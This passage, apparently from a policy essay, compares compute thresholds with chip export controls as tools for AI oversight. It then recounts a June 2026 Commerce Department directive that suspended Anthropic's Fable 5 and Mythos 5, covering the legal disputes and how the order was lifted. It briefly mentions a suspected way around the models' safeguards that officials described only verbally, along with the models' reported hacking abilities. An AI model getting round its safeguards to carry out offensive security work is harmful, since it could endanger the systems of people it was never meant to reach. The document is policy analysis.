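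Only people who propose another trigger for oversight can give this reply. Saying that a threshold misses dangerous models implies that oversight should reach more of them, or different ones. An opponent who offers no other way to find those models still has to explain why the government shouldn't look for them at all.

### Defending thresholds while calling chip controls futile

Defending compute thresholds while calling chip controls futile also seems inconsistent. A threshold is useful only if new and dangerous abilities take a lot of compute to develop. If they do, a country short of chips should get fewer of them or get them later.

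Whether someone can consistently call chip controls futile and support a domestic compute threshold depends on why they think the controls are futile. If they think clever engineers can now build a frontier model with few chips, that undermines the threshold too, because American startups can hire clever engineers. There is no contradiction if their reason is smuggling, chips rented abroad or Huawei's growing output. An American developer doesn't have to get around export controls, and its cloud provider can confirm how much computing it bought.

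The two policies also require delays of different lengths. A compute threshold works if officials can study a new ability for a few months before it spreads. Chip controls are meant to hold China back long enough to change the balance of power. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind in April 2026, which would give officials ample time to study a new ability but would be a disappointing lead over China.

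Graylin and Rosenwasser avoid this reversed charge because they don't defend compute thresholds. They want pre-release review and rules on issues such as child safety and liability, but they don't say that training compute should decide which models are covered. Their case against chip controls would make a threshold awkward for them to defend. They say that Chinese developers reached or approached the frontier "at a fraction of the cost", and if that is true of compute as well as money, a threshold would have missed those models.

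### The June 2026 directive

In all these arguments, export controls and domestic oversight are separate kinds of rule. On June 12, 2026, however, the Commerce Department used an export control as a form of domestic oversight. Its order briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market by requiring the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use them, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own US offices. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

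Anthropic said that officials had described the suspected way around its safeguards only verbally, and that it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department's concern a factual basis.

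The legal basis was much weaker. The letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in every country. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software remotely, without receiving the code, has not received an export.

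Other lawyers saw the same gap. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argued that neither the statute nor the regulation establishes that access is an export. Tech Policy Press pointed out that export law assumes an item moves from one country to another, while frontier models usually stay on servers in the United States. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

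The department lifted its restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, DW reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. He reserved the right to require a license again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

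An order aimed at foreigners had cut American customers off from an American product, and the company restored access by accepting conditions on how it would run its models. A domestic safety law would impose the same kinds of duty. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's hands-off approach to export restrictions on American models. A Lawfare article concluded that the deeper question was whether the country should have a licensing regime for such models, and when it should apply.

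Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the resemblance when they write that the administration "invoked exactly that authority" Amodei had asked for a few days earlier. Amodei wanted Congress to create a power limited to four risks, based on outside assessments and protected against political favoritism, whereas the department acted through a private letter under laws written for other purposes. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe models but that this order didn't meet its standards of transparency and fairness.

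For chips, the line between export controls and domestic rules is still fairly clear. Refusing to ship an H200 to Shanghai does not affect how a developer in California must test a model or when it can release it. Weights can also cross a border as a file, but when a model stays on American servers, an export rule has to sort its users by nationality instead. Such a rule would also restrict many of the people who build these models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs at up to 70%, though some of those people will be US citizens.

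A supporter of "controls only" can stay consistent by limiting export law to chips and weights. Once the law covers access to hosted models, officials can decide which American models stay on the market, without the published threshold or test that a domestic law would normally provide.
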